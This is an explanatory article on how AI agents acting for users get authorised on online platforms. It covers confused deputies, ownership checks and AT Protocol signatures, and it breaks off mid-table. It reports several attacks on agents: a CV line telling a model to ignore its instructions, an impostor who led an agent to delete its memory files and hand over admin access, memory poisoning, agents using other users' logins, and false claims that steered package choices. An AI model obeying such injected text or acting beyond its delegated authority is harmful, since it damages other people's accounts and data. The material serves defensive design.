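# Authorisation of AI agents that act for users on online platforms

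## What does it mean for an AI agent to act on a user's behalf?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, describes agents as software systems that "use data and algorithms to autonomously perform tasks". *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), by the AI security coalition CoSAI, distinguishes agents that run from start to finish with no active user from agents that act for a particular person and carry that person's identity and intent through the task. On an online platform, such as a social network, a shop or a shared document store, an agent acting for a person posts, deletes, buys or edits through that person's accounts.

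A language model needs surrounding software to take an action such as deleting a post. The software describes the available tools to the model, the model produces a structured call naming a tool and its arguments, and the software carries out the call and returns the result to the model as text. The planner is the component, usually a language model, that turns a request into a list of proposed actions. The executor is the component that carries out one proposed action by calling the platform.

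*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats the moment an agent calls a tool as the point where permission has to be settled. In an ordinary application, permission attaches to a logged-in user and a particular object. With an agent, one party asks, another component chooses the action, a third holds the password or key, and the platform receives only the resulting request. The use of such agents is spreading quickly. The review cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A growing share of those tools take actions.

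### An invented example

Alice, an invented user of a social network, tells her agent to delete "my old posts about my job". She has logged the agent in to her own account and to the account of a club that she helps run as an administrator. The planner searches the network and returns the addresses of three posts. One is on Alice's account, one is on the club's account, and one belongs to a stranger with the same display name as Alice. While the executor is working through the list, the club removes Alice as an administrator.

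This example involves no attack. Alice's request is ordinary, the planner's mistake is easy to understand, and the club had its own reasons for changing its administrators.

### The parties

In security engineering, a principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority can be represented, limited and audited. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals behind an agent's action in five layers, which apply to Alice's case as follows.

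| Layer | Principal | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human users and data subjects | Alice, the club's members and the stranger |
| 1 | Operator, which configures the agent, sets its policies and supplies its credentials | The company that runs the agent |
| 2 | Orchestrator, the main language model | The planner |
| 3 | Sub-agents with narrower tasks | The executor, if it has a model of its own |
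| 4 | Tool endpoints | The platform's interface for deleting posts |

The layers are numbered by authority, and the numbers show little about how the machines connect. Legitimate authority starts at Layer 0, and every later action should trace back to something a person there delegated. The operator can forbid what a user asks for, and it can also mistakenly offer a tool that a given user has no right to use. Surapani and colleagues give the planner no inherent trust, although it does most of the interpretation.

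In this scheme, the agent both acts on the platform and reads from it. Posts, replies and profile names enter the planner's context, and strangers wrote many of them. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two graphs, both needed for a sound decision about an action. One records who passed authority to whom, and the other records where each piece of information came from and where it may go.

Alice's case also shows that on a shared platform, the top layer can include more than the one user usually placed at the head of a single chain of delegation. The club and the stranger also have content at stake, although the stranger has not delegated anything to anyone.

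### Being able to act and being entitled to act

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorisation decides whether that party may perform this action on this object. An agent can present a valid credential and still lack authority for the request. For example, when Alice's executor calls the platform from the club's account, the platform may recognise the session correctly, but this does not establish whether Alice still has any authority over the club's posts.

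Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early editor's draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops identity standards, makes a related distinction. Functionality is what a system can do, and authority is the legitimate right to do it. An agent could find and delete every post about Alice's job without error and still exceed its authority. It could also do damage while staying within its authority, if someone had set its limits badly. Bucci and Lu add that an automated system can't create its own authority. Such a system exercises authority granted by a principal, who must have held the right or received it from someone else. Alice could give her agent power over the club's posts only because the club had first given some to her.

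Among people, rules and professional norms separate what someone can do from what they are entitled to do. Software needs explicit controls for this, and without them it acts to the limit of what it can do. Bucci and Lu also argue that older rules for delegates assumed a human who could notice an ambiguity and ask about it, and that automated systems do not replicate this judgment. The claim about automated systems is too strong for language models. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), the cooking assistant used as a running example asks which recipe its user prefers before it orders the ingredients. But a model that can ask will not necessarily ask at the right moment, and Alice's planner had no obvious reason to ask, because it had found three posts under names that it connected with her.

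The wording of a command does not settle the matter either. Siu and colleagues use the instruction to delete the file with ID 13, which can be a routine clean-up or the destruction of someone's data although the text is the same. What separates the cases is the execution context, which they write as

C_t = (p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t, E_t, S_auth,t, G).

Here p is the user's prompt, Tr_{t−1} the actions and observations so far, M_t the agent's memory, E_t the state of the outside systems, S_auth,t the set of authenticated sources, and G a graph of who has permission to reach what. For example, G might link a user to her own calendar but not to anyone else's. Whether an action is secure depends on this whole context. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that much of the necessary information is not explicitly available to a checking program, which has to infer, for example, which piece of text led the model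 to act. Their formalism therefore specifies what an ideal check would need, and real systems approximate such a check.

Because of the same difficulty, Surapani and colleagues treat the model's choice of a tool as a proposal. They leave the decision to an enforcement point, a component outside the model's control that allows or refuses the action.

### Delegation, impersonation and access tokens

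An agent can appear to a platform under its own identity or under the user's. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls the first delegation: the user gives the agent some of her rights, and the agent keeps its own identity while everyone understands that it represents her. The second is impersonation, in which the platform cannot tell that an agent is acting rather than the user. This most often happens when the agent logs in with the user's own credentials. Impersonation can still have limits, since a credential that identifies only the user may cover just a few operations or expire after one use.

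This matters when somebody later asks what happened. If Alice gave the agent her passwords and it deleted a club post, the platform's log will show that Alice deleted it, perhaps minutes after the club removed her. According to *Back to the Future*, NIST's blog post on agent identity, people now commonly give agents their personal and workplace credentials. The post describes consumer services as the harder case, because a business has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may struggle to tell the agent from the customer.

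The established alternative to sharing a password is an access token, a credential issued after consent that lets software call a service for a user. A token has a scope, which is the list of operations or data types it covers, and usually a limited lifetime. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the specification behind most such tokens, gives the example of a woman who lets a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in at a server the site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token, so the printing service never learns her password. If she had shared her password, the printing service would have had far more access than it needed, and she could not have cut it off without cutting off every other service that used the same password.

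Hardt's term "resource owner" is easy to misread. In OAuth, it means an entity capable of granting access to a protected resource, so it describes control over access. On the day Alice connected the agent, she could fill that role for the club's account even if she owned none of the content the club had published.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its privileges for a party who lacks them. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, in which Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

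Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. The engineers wanted the compiler to collect statistics on how customers used the programming language and write them to a file in SYSX, so they gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. Customers could also name a file in which the compiler should put debugging information. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and supplied it as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

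Hardy then considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write into other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write into SYSX, but someone with legitimate access might want output there. A special rule for BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and each new one would need its own rule. The code was correct until the engineers added the licence. Hardy blames "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler had one authority from the customer who ran it and another from its licence, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file.

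Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred what engineers call a capability: a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A customer who had no such reference for BILL could not have pointed the compiler at it. (Bucci and Lu use the same word in its everyday sense of technical ability.)

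Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, reduces the story to four conditions. Let U be the user, D the deputy, and (o, r) the privilege of performing operation o on resource r. The deputy is confused when

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the privilege;
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy has it;
3. U sends a request to D;
4. as a consequence, D performs o on r.

In Hardy's case, o is writing and r is the billing file. In Alice's case, o is deletion and r is the club's post. Like the compiler, the agent has authority from two sources, here her account and the club's, while it works through addresses that came from somewhere else. Whether the agent is a confused deputy depends on when one checks Alice's privileges, because Gallo's definition doesn't specify a time. She had authority over the club's account when she made her request, so the first condition failed then. If the agent can still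 use that account after her removal, all four conditions hold at the moment of deletion.

Language models add a new way to confuse a deputy, called prompt injection, in which a model treats text in a page, message or post as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one run of text and enforces no security boundary between them, so David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the likelihood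 and impact of confusion in a language model.

Siu and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which an attack is an indirect prompt injection (one that arrives through outside content) only if the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and takes an action that does not serve the user's task. This narrower definition is useful in practice because a user may well keep instructions for her agent in a document, and a filter that blocked every embedded instruction would block those too. If a reply under one of Alice's posts told her agent to delete her whole account and the agent obeyed, the attack would meet both conditions.

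### Two questions

The word "my" in Alice's request can mean the posts she wrote, the posts on her account, or the posts on any account she runs. If she wrote the club's post herself, it is hers by authorship, although it belongs to the club's account. The stranger's post is not hers in any of these senses, although a search by display name would make it appear to be. The agent therefore needs to establish whose each post is before it acts on any of the three. The evidence may come from the platform record, meaning the data that the platform holds on an object, such as its owner's account identifier and its version. On some networks, it may also come from a decentralised identifier, a permanent account identifier that resolves to a document giving the account's current keys.

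A correct answer is not enough to permit the deletion, because the agent also has to know whether it still has authority to delete this post. Alice's instruction, the logins she set up and the planner's list all date from before the club removed her. The deletion comes afterwards, at the commit point, which is the last moment when a system can still withhold a change. The club owned the post throughout, but Alice's authority over it ended partway through the task, while the executor still had the club's login and the post's address.

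## How can an agent tell whose content it is about to change?

Alice's agent has the addresses of three posts and several kinds of evidence about who owns them. Each post has a display name, and its text may include claims about who wrote it. The agent may also have notes from earlier sessions, and Alice has said the posts are hers. The platform's record of each post includes an owner identifier. These sources can disagree, so the agent needs a way to rank them.

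The ranking below orders evidence of ownership from weakest to strongest. It is based on who can write each piece of evidence, because anyone who can write it can also forge it.

| Evidence | Who can write it | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | Any account holder | Finding candidates |
| Claim in a post or profile | Whoever wrote the text | Learning what the writer wants readers to believe |
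| Note in the agent's memory | The agent, and anyone whose words or files reach its memory | Recalling an owner, if the note came from a verified login |
| The user's own statement | The user, or someone posing as the user | Learning what the user means |
| Owner identifier in the platform record | The platform | Establishing which account owns the object |

Alice's statement is the best evidence of what she meant by "my", but it doesn't make a stranger's post hers.

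### Names and stable identifiers

A stable identifier is a number or string that stays with an account when its holder changes the display name. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Discord, a chat service, in which an agent used the identifier in one place and the display name in another. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents and trying to break them. The agents had email accounts, file storage and a command line, and each had a human owner.

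A researcher repeatedly asked Ash, an agent owned by Chris, for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the Discord user ID had not changed and refused again.

The researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash under the false name. Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or to the suspicions it had recorded. It inferred from the display name and the tone of the messages that the researcher was its owner. It followed the impostor's instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of people, and to reassign administrative access.

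This single demonstration shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. In the original channel, Ash could compare the user ID with the one behind the earlier messages, but in the new channel it had no trusted ID to compare with. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's standing instructions, but note that this solves the problem for only one platform. Where the ID is stored also matters, because the agents in this experiment could edit their own instruction files. Anyone who talked Ash into an edit could have replaced the ID along with the other instructions.

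### Notes in the agent's memory

An agent's memory can contain content from other people, even though it seems more trustworthy than a stranger's profile because the agent wrote it. In another case in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for its Discord server and save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document. A table of banned members later appeared in it, and when he asked Ash to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server.

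Memory can also mislead an agent without an attacker. Some assistants pool their memories across many users, so a password saved while an agent served one person may turn up while it serves another. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) measured how often this leads to harm. The study used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps with 99 users whose accounts an agent can log in to and change, and built a shared memory store from 763 past logins.

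In the main configuration, a search of the store returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, but the agents rarely used one. DeepSeek Flash used another user's login in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

So and colleagues then designed a stress test to provoke the mistake. They replaced the user's login for one app with another person's valid login, under a heading that presented it as the user's own. When the entry didn't name its owner, each of seven models used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 runs.

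The study separates three events. Let E be the exposure of the agent to someone else's login, B the use of that login, and S a change in the other person's account. Then

Pr[S] = Pr[E] × Pr[B | E] × Pr[S | B].

Every run in the stress test included a foreign login, so Pr[E] = 1. Claude Sonnet 5 used that login in 31 of 35 runs and changed the other account in 15 of those 31, so the rate of harm was 1 × 31/35 × 15/31 = 15/35, or about 43%. The formula assumes that an agent can enter another account only with a login from its prompt, and that an account changes only through its own sessions. The second assumption fails on platforms with sharing or messaging, where the formula covers only the harm done by using the wrong login.

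The wording of the notes made a large difference to misuse. So and colleagues compared notes that began "Earlier session" with otherwise identical notes that began "Earlier session for" followed by the owner's name. Across 305 paired runs, adding the name reduced the number with misuse from 92 to 1. Putting the owner's name in a tag at the end of an ordinary record reduced misuse from 28 runs to none for Grok 4.7, but only from 31 to 28 for Sonnet 5. Adding an instruction to use only the requester's own logins reduced Sonnet 5's misuse of unlabelled records from 31 runs to 25.

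An ownership label works because the model relies on it, so a false label can mislead the model. When So and colleagues wrongly named the requester as the owner at the start of each entry, DeepSeek Flash used the other person's login in 32 of 35 runs and Sonnet 5 did so in 30, about as often as with no label. Labelling the notes correctly also created a risk, because an unverified claim in the prompt could then direct the agent to a particular person's account. The two models acted in that account in 9 and 8 of 10 runs with the claim and in none without it.

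So et al. conclude that a memory system should take the owner's name from an authenticated session and keep each user's store separate. Agents that logged in to someone else's account seldom caught the error afterwards. DeepSeek Flash looked up the account's profile in 12 of 98 such runs, and Sonnet 5 did so in 5 of 116. AppWorld's own success tests did not reliably catch the error either, since 29 runs passed them while using someone else's account. In one of these, DeepSeek Flash bought the requested earbuds with another user's saved card and passed all nine tests.

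These figures come from one simulated environment, and the stress test provides little evidence of how often deployed agents make the mistake. The study also leaves out authorised delegation, so its measure would count Alice's use of the club's login as misuse even when the club allowed it.

### Claims in the text

Text on a platform often contains claims about other people's things. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) studied agents that choose between two software packages in a public registry. One publisher added a sentence to its own package's description, falsely saying that development of the rival package had stopped. The sentence gave the agent no instruction, and the publisher posted it from a genuine account. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose that publisher's package in all 90 trials, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 66 of 90. Without the sentence, neither model made the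 wrong choice in any trial.

An obvious repair is to tell the model who is speaking. Louck and colleagues rewrote every description as attributed speech from its publisher, and the attack still succeeded in 72 of 72 trials. The agent repeated the attribution and then reasoned from the claim anyway. They concluded that the surrounding system has to act on the speaker's identity, and they proposed a rule that it can apply:

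ADMISSIBLE(s, u, p, v) = true if s = u or s ∈ AUTHORITY(p), and false otherwise.

Here s is the account that makes the claim, u is the party the claim is about, p is the kind of fact claimed and v is the value given for it. AUTHORITY(p) is the set of parties the platform has designated to make claims of kind p. For example, a publisher may describe its own package, but only the platform may mark a package as withdrawn. The result doesn't depend on v, so the system doesn't need to check whether the claim is true.

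The rule flagged all 72 attacks and only 6 of 645 pairs of honest entries. When used to decide which entries to alter, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and interfered with none of 348 honest choices.

For Alice's agent, the rule would exclude a post in which a stranger says that some third account is Alice's. It would admit a profile that says "I'm Alice, and these are my posts", because the speaker and the subject are the same account. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can't stop claims about oneself, which an impostor is likely to make. Alice's agent can still use their method for setting s, which takes it from an identity field that the platform writes and ignores what the text says about its own author.

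They also list what their method still has to trust:

- the platform's link between an entry and its publisher;
- the assumption that a name refers to only one entry;
- the software that turns prose into a structured claim;
- the choice of who belongs in AUTHORITY(p);
- the assumption that every entry passes through the check;
- the component that picks out the offending sentence.

Converting prose into a structured claim can introduce errors. When two models screened the same 600 honest pairs, one flagged 6 and the other flagged 4, but both flagged only 2 of the same pairs. An agent that needs to know who owns a post can avoid this conversion by comparing two identifiers. It still has to trust the platform's link between post and account, and check that the address leads to the post it intends to change.

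### The ownership check

Let C be the set of identifiers of the accounts that the user has proved they control, usually by logging in. For an object x, let owner(x) be the owner identifier in the platform's record of x. The check runs as follows.

1. The executor fetches x from the platform, using the address it received. It disregards any description that came with the address, including the planner's claim that the post is Alice's.
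2. It reads owner(x) from the field that the platform fills in. The display name and the text of the post play no part.
3. Ordinary code tests whether owner(x) is in C, and requires an exact match.
4. If it is, ownership is settled and the agent turns to the question of authority. If it isn't, or if the record has no owner identifier, the agent refuses or asks the user.

C must also come from the platform. When Alice logs in, the platform can return the identifier of the account she logged in to, and the agent's software can store it as C where the model can't change it. If the agent filled in C from names in its own notes, the check would be only as reliable as those notes.

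An agent needs to compare the post's owner with the accounts of the person who made the request, not just with the account it is using. If the agent has logged in to the wrong person's account, as the agents in AppWorld did, every post there belongs to that account, so comparing the post with the account in use won't reveal the error.

Asking the user helps when the agent is unsure what she meant. If the agent shows Alice the third post, she may recognise it as a stranger's and withdraw her request to change it. She might also say that it comes from an old account of hers, which could be true. The agent can then invite her to log in to that account, which would add its identifier to C. Without that login, the agent has only her claim, which anyone could make.

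### The Instagram resets

Between April and May 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted support tool for people who had lost access to their accounts. Meta, which owns Instagram, confirmed this in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general. When someone asked for a password reset link, the tool sent it to the email address they gave without checking that the address belonged to the account. The system should have rejected requests where it didn't. Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the account holder had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof at login.

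The account record held the right email address throughout, but the system didn't check the request against it. Meta says the AI tool itself "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path" for the missing check. It disabled the tool and promised to fix the check before relaunching it.

Meta told Maine's attorney general that 20,225 people were potentially affected, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*. Some of them may have used the reset legitimately, so the true number of victims could be smaller. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, gives the same figure as a minimum, which doesn't fit Meta's explanation of its count. He also reports, from Maine's listing, that the attacks began around 17 April. Meta says it discovered them on 31 May.

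Other details are less certain. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) relayed a report that the attackers first had to make their location appear to match the account holder's. If so, the tool did check some evidence, but an attacker could fake it. Engadget also wrote that two-factor authentication gave no protection, but Meta's letter contradicts this. News reports linked the tool to the takeover of an Obama White House account. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, Meta confirmed the hack but disputed that the hackers had used this method.

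Although the tool worked for the platform and Alice's agent works for her, the case also shows a limit of her agent's check. Once a thief has reset the password and logged in, the platform treats the thief as the account holder, and an agent working for the thief would find a matching owner identifier on every post on the account. The check establishes which account owns a post, but it relies on the platform's login and recovery procedures to establish who controls that account.

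### When authorship, control and permission come apart

Alice may have written the club's post even though the club owns it. Author and owner often differ in this way, and who may delete what depends on each platform's rules. The table gives some plausible arrangements on a social network like Alice's.

| Object | Who wrote the words | Account in the owner field | Who may remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
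| A post Alice wrote for the club | Alice | The club | The club's current administrators |
| A stranger's post in a group Alice moderates | The stranger | The stranger | The stranger, or a moderator within the group's rules |
| A stranger's reply under Alice's post | The stranger | The stranger | The stranger; perhaps Alice, if the platform lets her |
| Alice's repost of a stranger's post | The stranger | Alice, for the repost | Alice, for the repost only |
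| A stranger's repost of Alice's post | Alice | The stranger, for the repost | The stranger |

When several administrators share a club's account, the owner identifier shows that a post belongs to the club but not which administrator wrote it. Some platforms may keep that information elsewhere, and in some systems a cryptographic signature could tie the text to a particular key. But proof that an administrator wrote a post would not establish that she may delete it, because the club may want to keep what its former administrators published in its name.

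The ownership check can be too strict for moderators. If Alice asks her agent to clear spam from a group she moderates, every spam post will belong to somebody else, and the check will block every deletion. The second half of Louck and colleagues' rule suggests a remedy, although they wrote it for claims, not deletions. For each group, the platform could designate the accounts that may perform each action on other people's posts. The accounts allowed to remove posts can differ from those allowed to edit them, since a moderator may have good reason to take down a stranger's post but none to rewrite it. The platform and the group decide which accounts have each permission, and the agent can only look this up.

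An agent should use a moderator's power only when the user has asked for moderation. Suppose Alice asks it to delete "my old posts" and the list includes a stranger's post in her group. The platform would accept the deletion because she is a moderator, but she didn't ask for any moderation. The agent would be using a power granted for one purpose to serve another, much as Hardy's compiler did when it overwrote the billing file. For each deletion, the agent should therefore record whether it relies on ownership or on a moderator's role.

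A reply under Alice's post has its own owner identifier, so the check correctly treats it as someone else's. But the check looks at one object at a time, so it lets Alice's agent delete her post even though the platform may then remove the replies or leave them without their context. Users probably accept this on most social networks. The agent has more reason to warn the user first in a shared document, where one deletion can destroy weeks of a colleague's comments.

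A repost and the original can have different owners, so an agent has to read the identifier of the one it is about to change. If Alice reposted a stranger's article, the text is the stranger's but the repost is hers to remove. An agent that follows the link and reads the owner of the original will refuse a legitimate deletion. An agent that checks the repost but sends the deletion to the original's address will try to change an object it hasn't checked. If a stranger reposted Alice's words, she wrote the text, but the repost belongs to an account she doesn't control.

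### Alice's three addresses

Suppose Alice's account has the identifier 4417, the club's has 9020 and the stranger's has 6358. Alice's two logins give C = {4417, 9020}.

| Post | Display name | Owner identifier | In C? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Alice's account | Alice | 4417 | Yes | Goes on to check its authority |
| On the club's account | The club | 9020 | Yes | Asks Alice whether she meant it |
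| On the stranger's account | Alice | 6358 | No | Refuses, or shows Alice the mismatch |

The identifiers separate the stranger's post from Alice's at once, without any judgment about writing style or subject matter.

The club's post passes the comparison, but only because C includes an account that Alice runs for other people. The agent should record that difference when she logs in, so that it doesn't treat 9020 as hers in the same sense as 4417. If Alice confirms that she meant the club's post, the agent should still ask the platform what role she has now before deleting it. The club may have removed her as an administrator, and 9020 stays in C until something takes it out.

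## What do decentralised identifiers and signed records prove?

Alice's agent found the owner of each post by reading a field that the platform had filled in, which the agent couldn't check. The AT Protocol, the open network design used by the social network Bluesky, allows an independent check. This check can prove that someone with an account's signing key put a particular record in that account's collection, but it can't prove who used the key or that the user wants the record changed.

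### From a name to a signed record

An account on the AT Protocol has a handle, which is a domain name such as alice.example, and a decentralised identifier (DID), which stays the same when the handle changes. According to the AT Protocol documentation, software can find the DID from the handle through either an entry in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, or a file on the handle's website. The software then uses the DID to look up a DID document. Under AT Protocol's *DID* specification, this document lists the account's current public signing key, the server that hosts its data, and the handle it claims.

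Software has to check the handle in both directions, because people can put any handle in their own DID document. The stranger in Alice's case could claim alice.example, but a lookup of that handle leads to Alice's DID, so the claim fails.

Each account's host stores its posts, likes and other records in a repository. *Authenticated Transfer*, a draft internet standard (Holmgren and Newbold, 2026), arranges these records in a tree of hashes. A hash is a short string computed from data, and any change to the data produces a different one. Each node of the tree contains the hashes of the records and nodes directly below it, so the top node's hash depends on every record in the repository. After each change, the account's key is used to sign a commit, a small object that contains the account's DID, the top hash and a revision marker that increases over time. This signature covers the whole repository,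 and the records have no signatures of their own.

### Two kinds of DID

The AT Protocol supports two kinds of DID, which differ in who can change the document. The kind called did:plc relies on a public log of signed operations, which a central directory server keeps. The first operation lists the account's initial keys, handle and host, and its hash determines the identifier. According to DID PLC's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025),

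DID = "did:plc:" + first 24 characters of base32(SHA-256(signed first operation)),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and base32 writes its output as letters and digits. Anyone can repeat this calculation from the log, so the directory can't attach a different first operation to Alice's DID.

Every later operation contains the hash of an earlier one and a signature from a rotation key. Rotation keys control the DID document, while the signing key only signs the repository. An account has one to five rotation keys, ranked by authority, and for 72 hours a higher key can undo what a lower key did. Suppose Alice keeps the higher of two keys at home and her host keeps the lower one. At 9 am on Monday, a thief uses the host's key to replace both. If Alice signs a new operation that continues from the last genuine one by 9 am on Thursday, the directory will nullify the thief's change.

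The other kind, did:web, contains a domain name, as in did:web:club.example, and the DID document is a file on that domain. It needs no central directory, but whoever controls the domain controls the identity. Syverson and Gerakines point out in *Onions in the ATmosphere* (2026) that an attacker can therefore take over a did:web identity by hijacking the domain's DNS entries or its web encryption.

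| | did:plc | did:web |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the document | Log of signed operations in a central directory | File on the account's domain |
| Who can change it | Holders of the rotation keys | Whoever controls the domain |
| History of keys | Public, with timestamps | None |
| Recovery after a takeover | Within 72 hours, with a higher rotation key | None if the domain is lost |

The difference matters for an agent that stores DIDs to compare later. If the club used did:web and let its domain lapse, someone else could buy the domain and publish a new key under the same DID. The stored DID would still match, even though the account had a new holder.

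### Checking one post by hand

Suppose that Alice's network runs on the AT Protocol, and that the planner returns this invented address for the first post:

`at://did:plc:a7k2mqx4hd5tzwn3rvb6cyjp/app.bsky.feed.post/3mb4xq7ktz52r`

The address contains the account's DID, the type of record, and a key that identifies one record of that type. The agent's software can check the post in six steps.

1. It reads the DID from the address. Some addresses contain a handle instead, but AT Protocol's *AT URI Scheme (at://)* recommends the DID for references, because a handle can pass to another account and take the address with it.
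2. It resolves the DID through the directory and confirms that the document contains the same DID. It takes the public signing key K and the host's location from the document.
3. It asks the host for the post, the current commit, and the tree nodes that connect them.
4. It hashes the post and finds the result in the node that lists this record. It then hashes that node, finds the result in the node above, and continues to the top. The top hash must equal the one in the commit.
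5. It confirms that the commit contains the DID from step 1, and uses K to test the signature against the rest of the commit.
6. It compares the DID with those of the accounts that Alice has proved she controls.

Let h be the hash function, N₀ the top node and N₁ the node below it that lists the post. Steps 4 and 5 then require

h(post) ∈ N₁, h(N₁) ∈ N₀, h(N₀) = commit.data, commit.did = DID, and Verify(K, commit without signature, signature) = true.

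Alice's own DID, which the agent needs for step 6, comes from her login. The login server returns a DID, but AT Protocol's *OAuth* specification requires software to resolve that DID and confirm that the account's host uses this login server. Without this check, a malicious server could report a successful login to anyone's account.

The stranger's post would also pass the first five steps, because the stranger's key validly signed the stranger's repository. Only the comparison in step 6 rejects it, and the agent needs only the DID in the address to make that comparison. The signature protects against copies that somebody altered on the way. This matters if the agent gets a post from a search service, or reads its text to decide whether it is about Alice's job.

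The commit includes the account's DID because DID PLC allows several accounts to share a signing key, so a signature alone might match more than one of them. IETF's *Authenticated Transfer (atp)*, the charter of the internet standards group working on the protocol, lists transplanting signatures among the attacks that verification has to prevent, along with false content and unauthorised changes.

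### Tying an approval to one version

An address leads to the current record, which the account can change without changing the address. A content identifier (CID) identifies the record's content. To make the CID, software encodes the record in a fixed binary form, hashes it with SHA-256 and adds a short prefix. Every program uses the same encoding, so two programs with the same record get the same CID. Editing the record changes its CID.

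A strong reference combines a record's address with its CID. A reply on the AT Protocol can use one to show which version of a post it answers, and an approval can work in the same way. For example, Alice's agent shows her the club's post, and she agrees to delete it. The agent saves the post's address and CID with her answer. If another administrator then replaces the text with an announcement that the club still needs, the address will be the same but the CID won't match the saved one. The agent can then tell that Alice approved deleting an earlier version, and ask her again.

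A strong reference doesn't preserve the record or give anyone permission to read it. If the club deletes the old version, the agent can still use the CID to show that the new text is different, but it can't recover the old text from it.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature from the club's account doesn't show that the person behind it had authority to act for the club. If Alice's old login still works after the club removes her, anything she posts through it will have a valid signature from the club's key. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026), a design study of agents that trade for companies, leaves the question of authority to rules outside the protocol. On Bluesky, organisations called "trusted verifiers" can vouch for accounts affiliated with them, but Syverson and Gerakines estimate that this verification is available to only about 0.017% of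 handles. It also doesn't show what the account's holder may do for the organisation.

The signature also doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote the record. Apps usually send their changes to the host, which signs the new commit. The broadest write permission in the AT Protocol specification, which the protocol's developers plan to retire, lets an app create, edit or delete any type of record. The host may know which app sent a request, but the signature is the same whether Alice typed the post or her agent generated it. Counting DIDs doesn't show how many people there are, either. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) found 66.9 million DID documents in the directory, while Bluesky had nearly 40 million users.

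Software that publishes for several agents can sign as the wrong one. Eberhardt and Habiba built a "bridge" that passes messages to agents and publishes their replies with credentials it holds. Before publishing, the bridge checks that it has a login for the requested account, but not that the caller may use that account. If an agent's credentials are missing, the bridge can publish the reply from its own account instead. The signature would be valid in either case, so it would not prove which agent wrote the reply. Eberhardt and Habiba consider neither behaviour safe enough for business commitments.

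Old signatures are harder to verify because a commit doesn't record which key signed it. An account that changes its signing key has to publish a new commit, so the current key always verifies the current commit but may not verify one that someone saved last year. With did:plc, a verifier can look up last year's key in the log, but did:web keeps no such history. Even with the right key, a verifier may not be able to tell when the commit was signed. The signer supplies the time in the revision marker, so someone who stole a retired key could backdate a forgery. A verifier needs separate evidence that the commit existed while the key was valid, such as a copy that another party saved at the time.

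A valid signature on a saved copy also doesn't prove that the record still exists. Holmgren and Newbold's repositories contain only current records, with no information about earlier ones. When Singh and colleagues looked up posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled in 2025, they recovered the posts behind about 10.7 million of 15.7 million labels. Deleted posts or unreachable hosts could explain the gap, and an agent that fails to fetch a post can't always tell which is the cause. A missing post may also return, because hosts can reverse even account deletions and takedowns, and often do, according to the AT Protocol documentation.

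Alice's agent can delete a post from her repository, but not the copies that other services may have kept. Those services receive a stream of new records as accounts publish them.

Finally, a valid signature on Alice's post does not show whether she wants to delete it. Her key may have signed it years ago, when she wanted people to read it. A signed record of her approval would be better evidence, but if the agent has broad write access to her account, it could publish that approval itself. The signature would then prove only that the approval came from her account.

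### The airline and the hotels

In a November 2026 study, Eberhardt and Habiba of IBM examined whether signed records could support agreements between companies' agents. They listed six requirements and found AT Protocol mechanisms for five.

| Requirement | Mechanism | What remains open |
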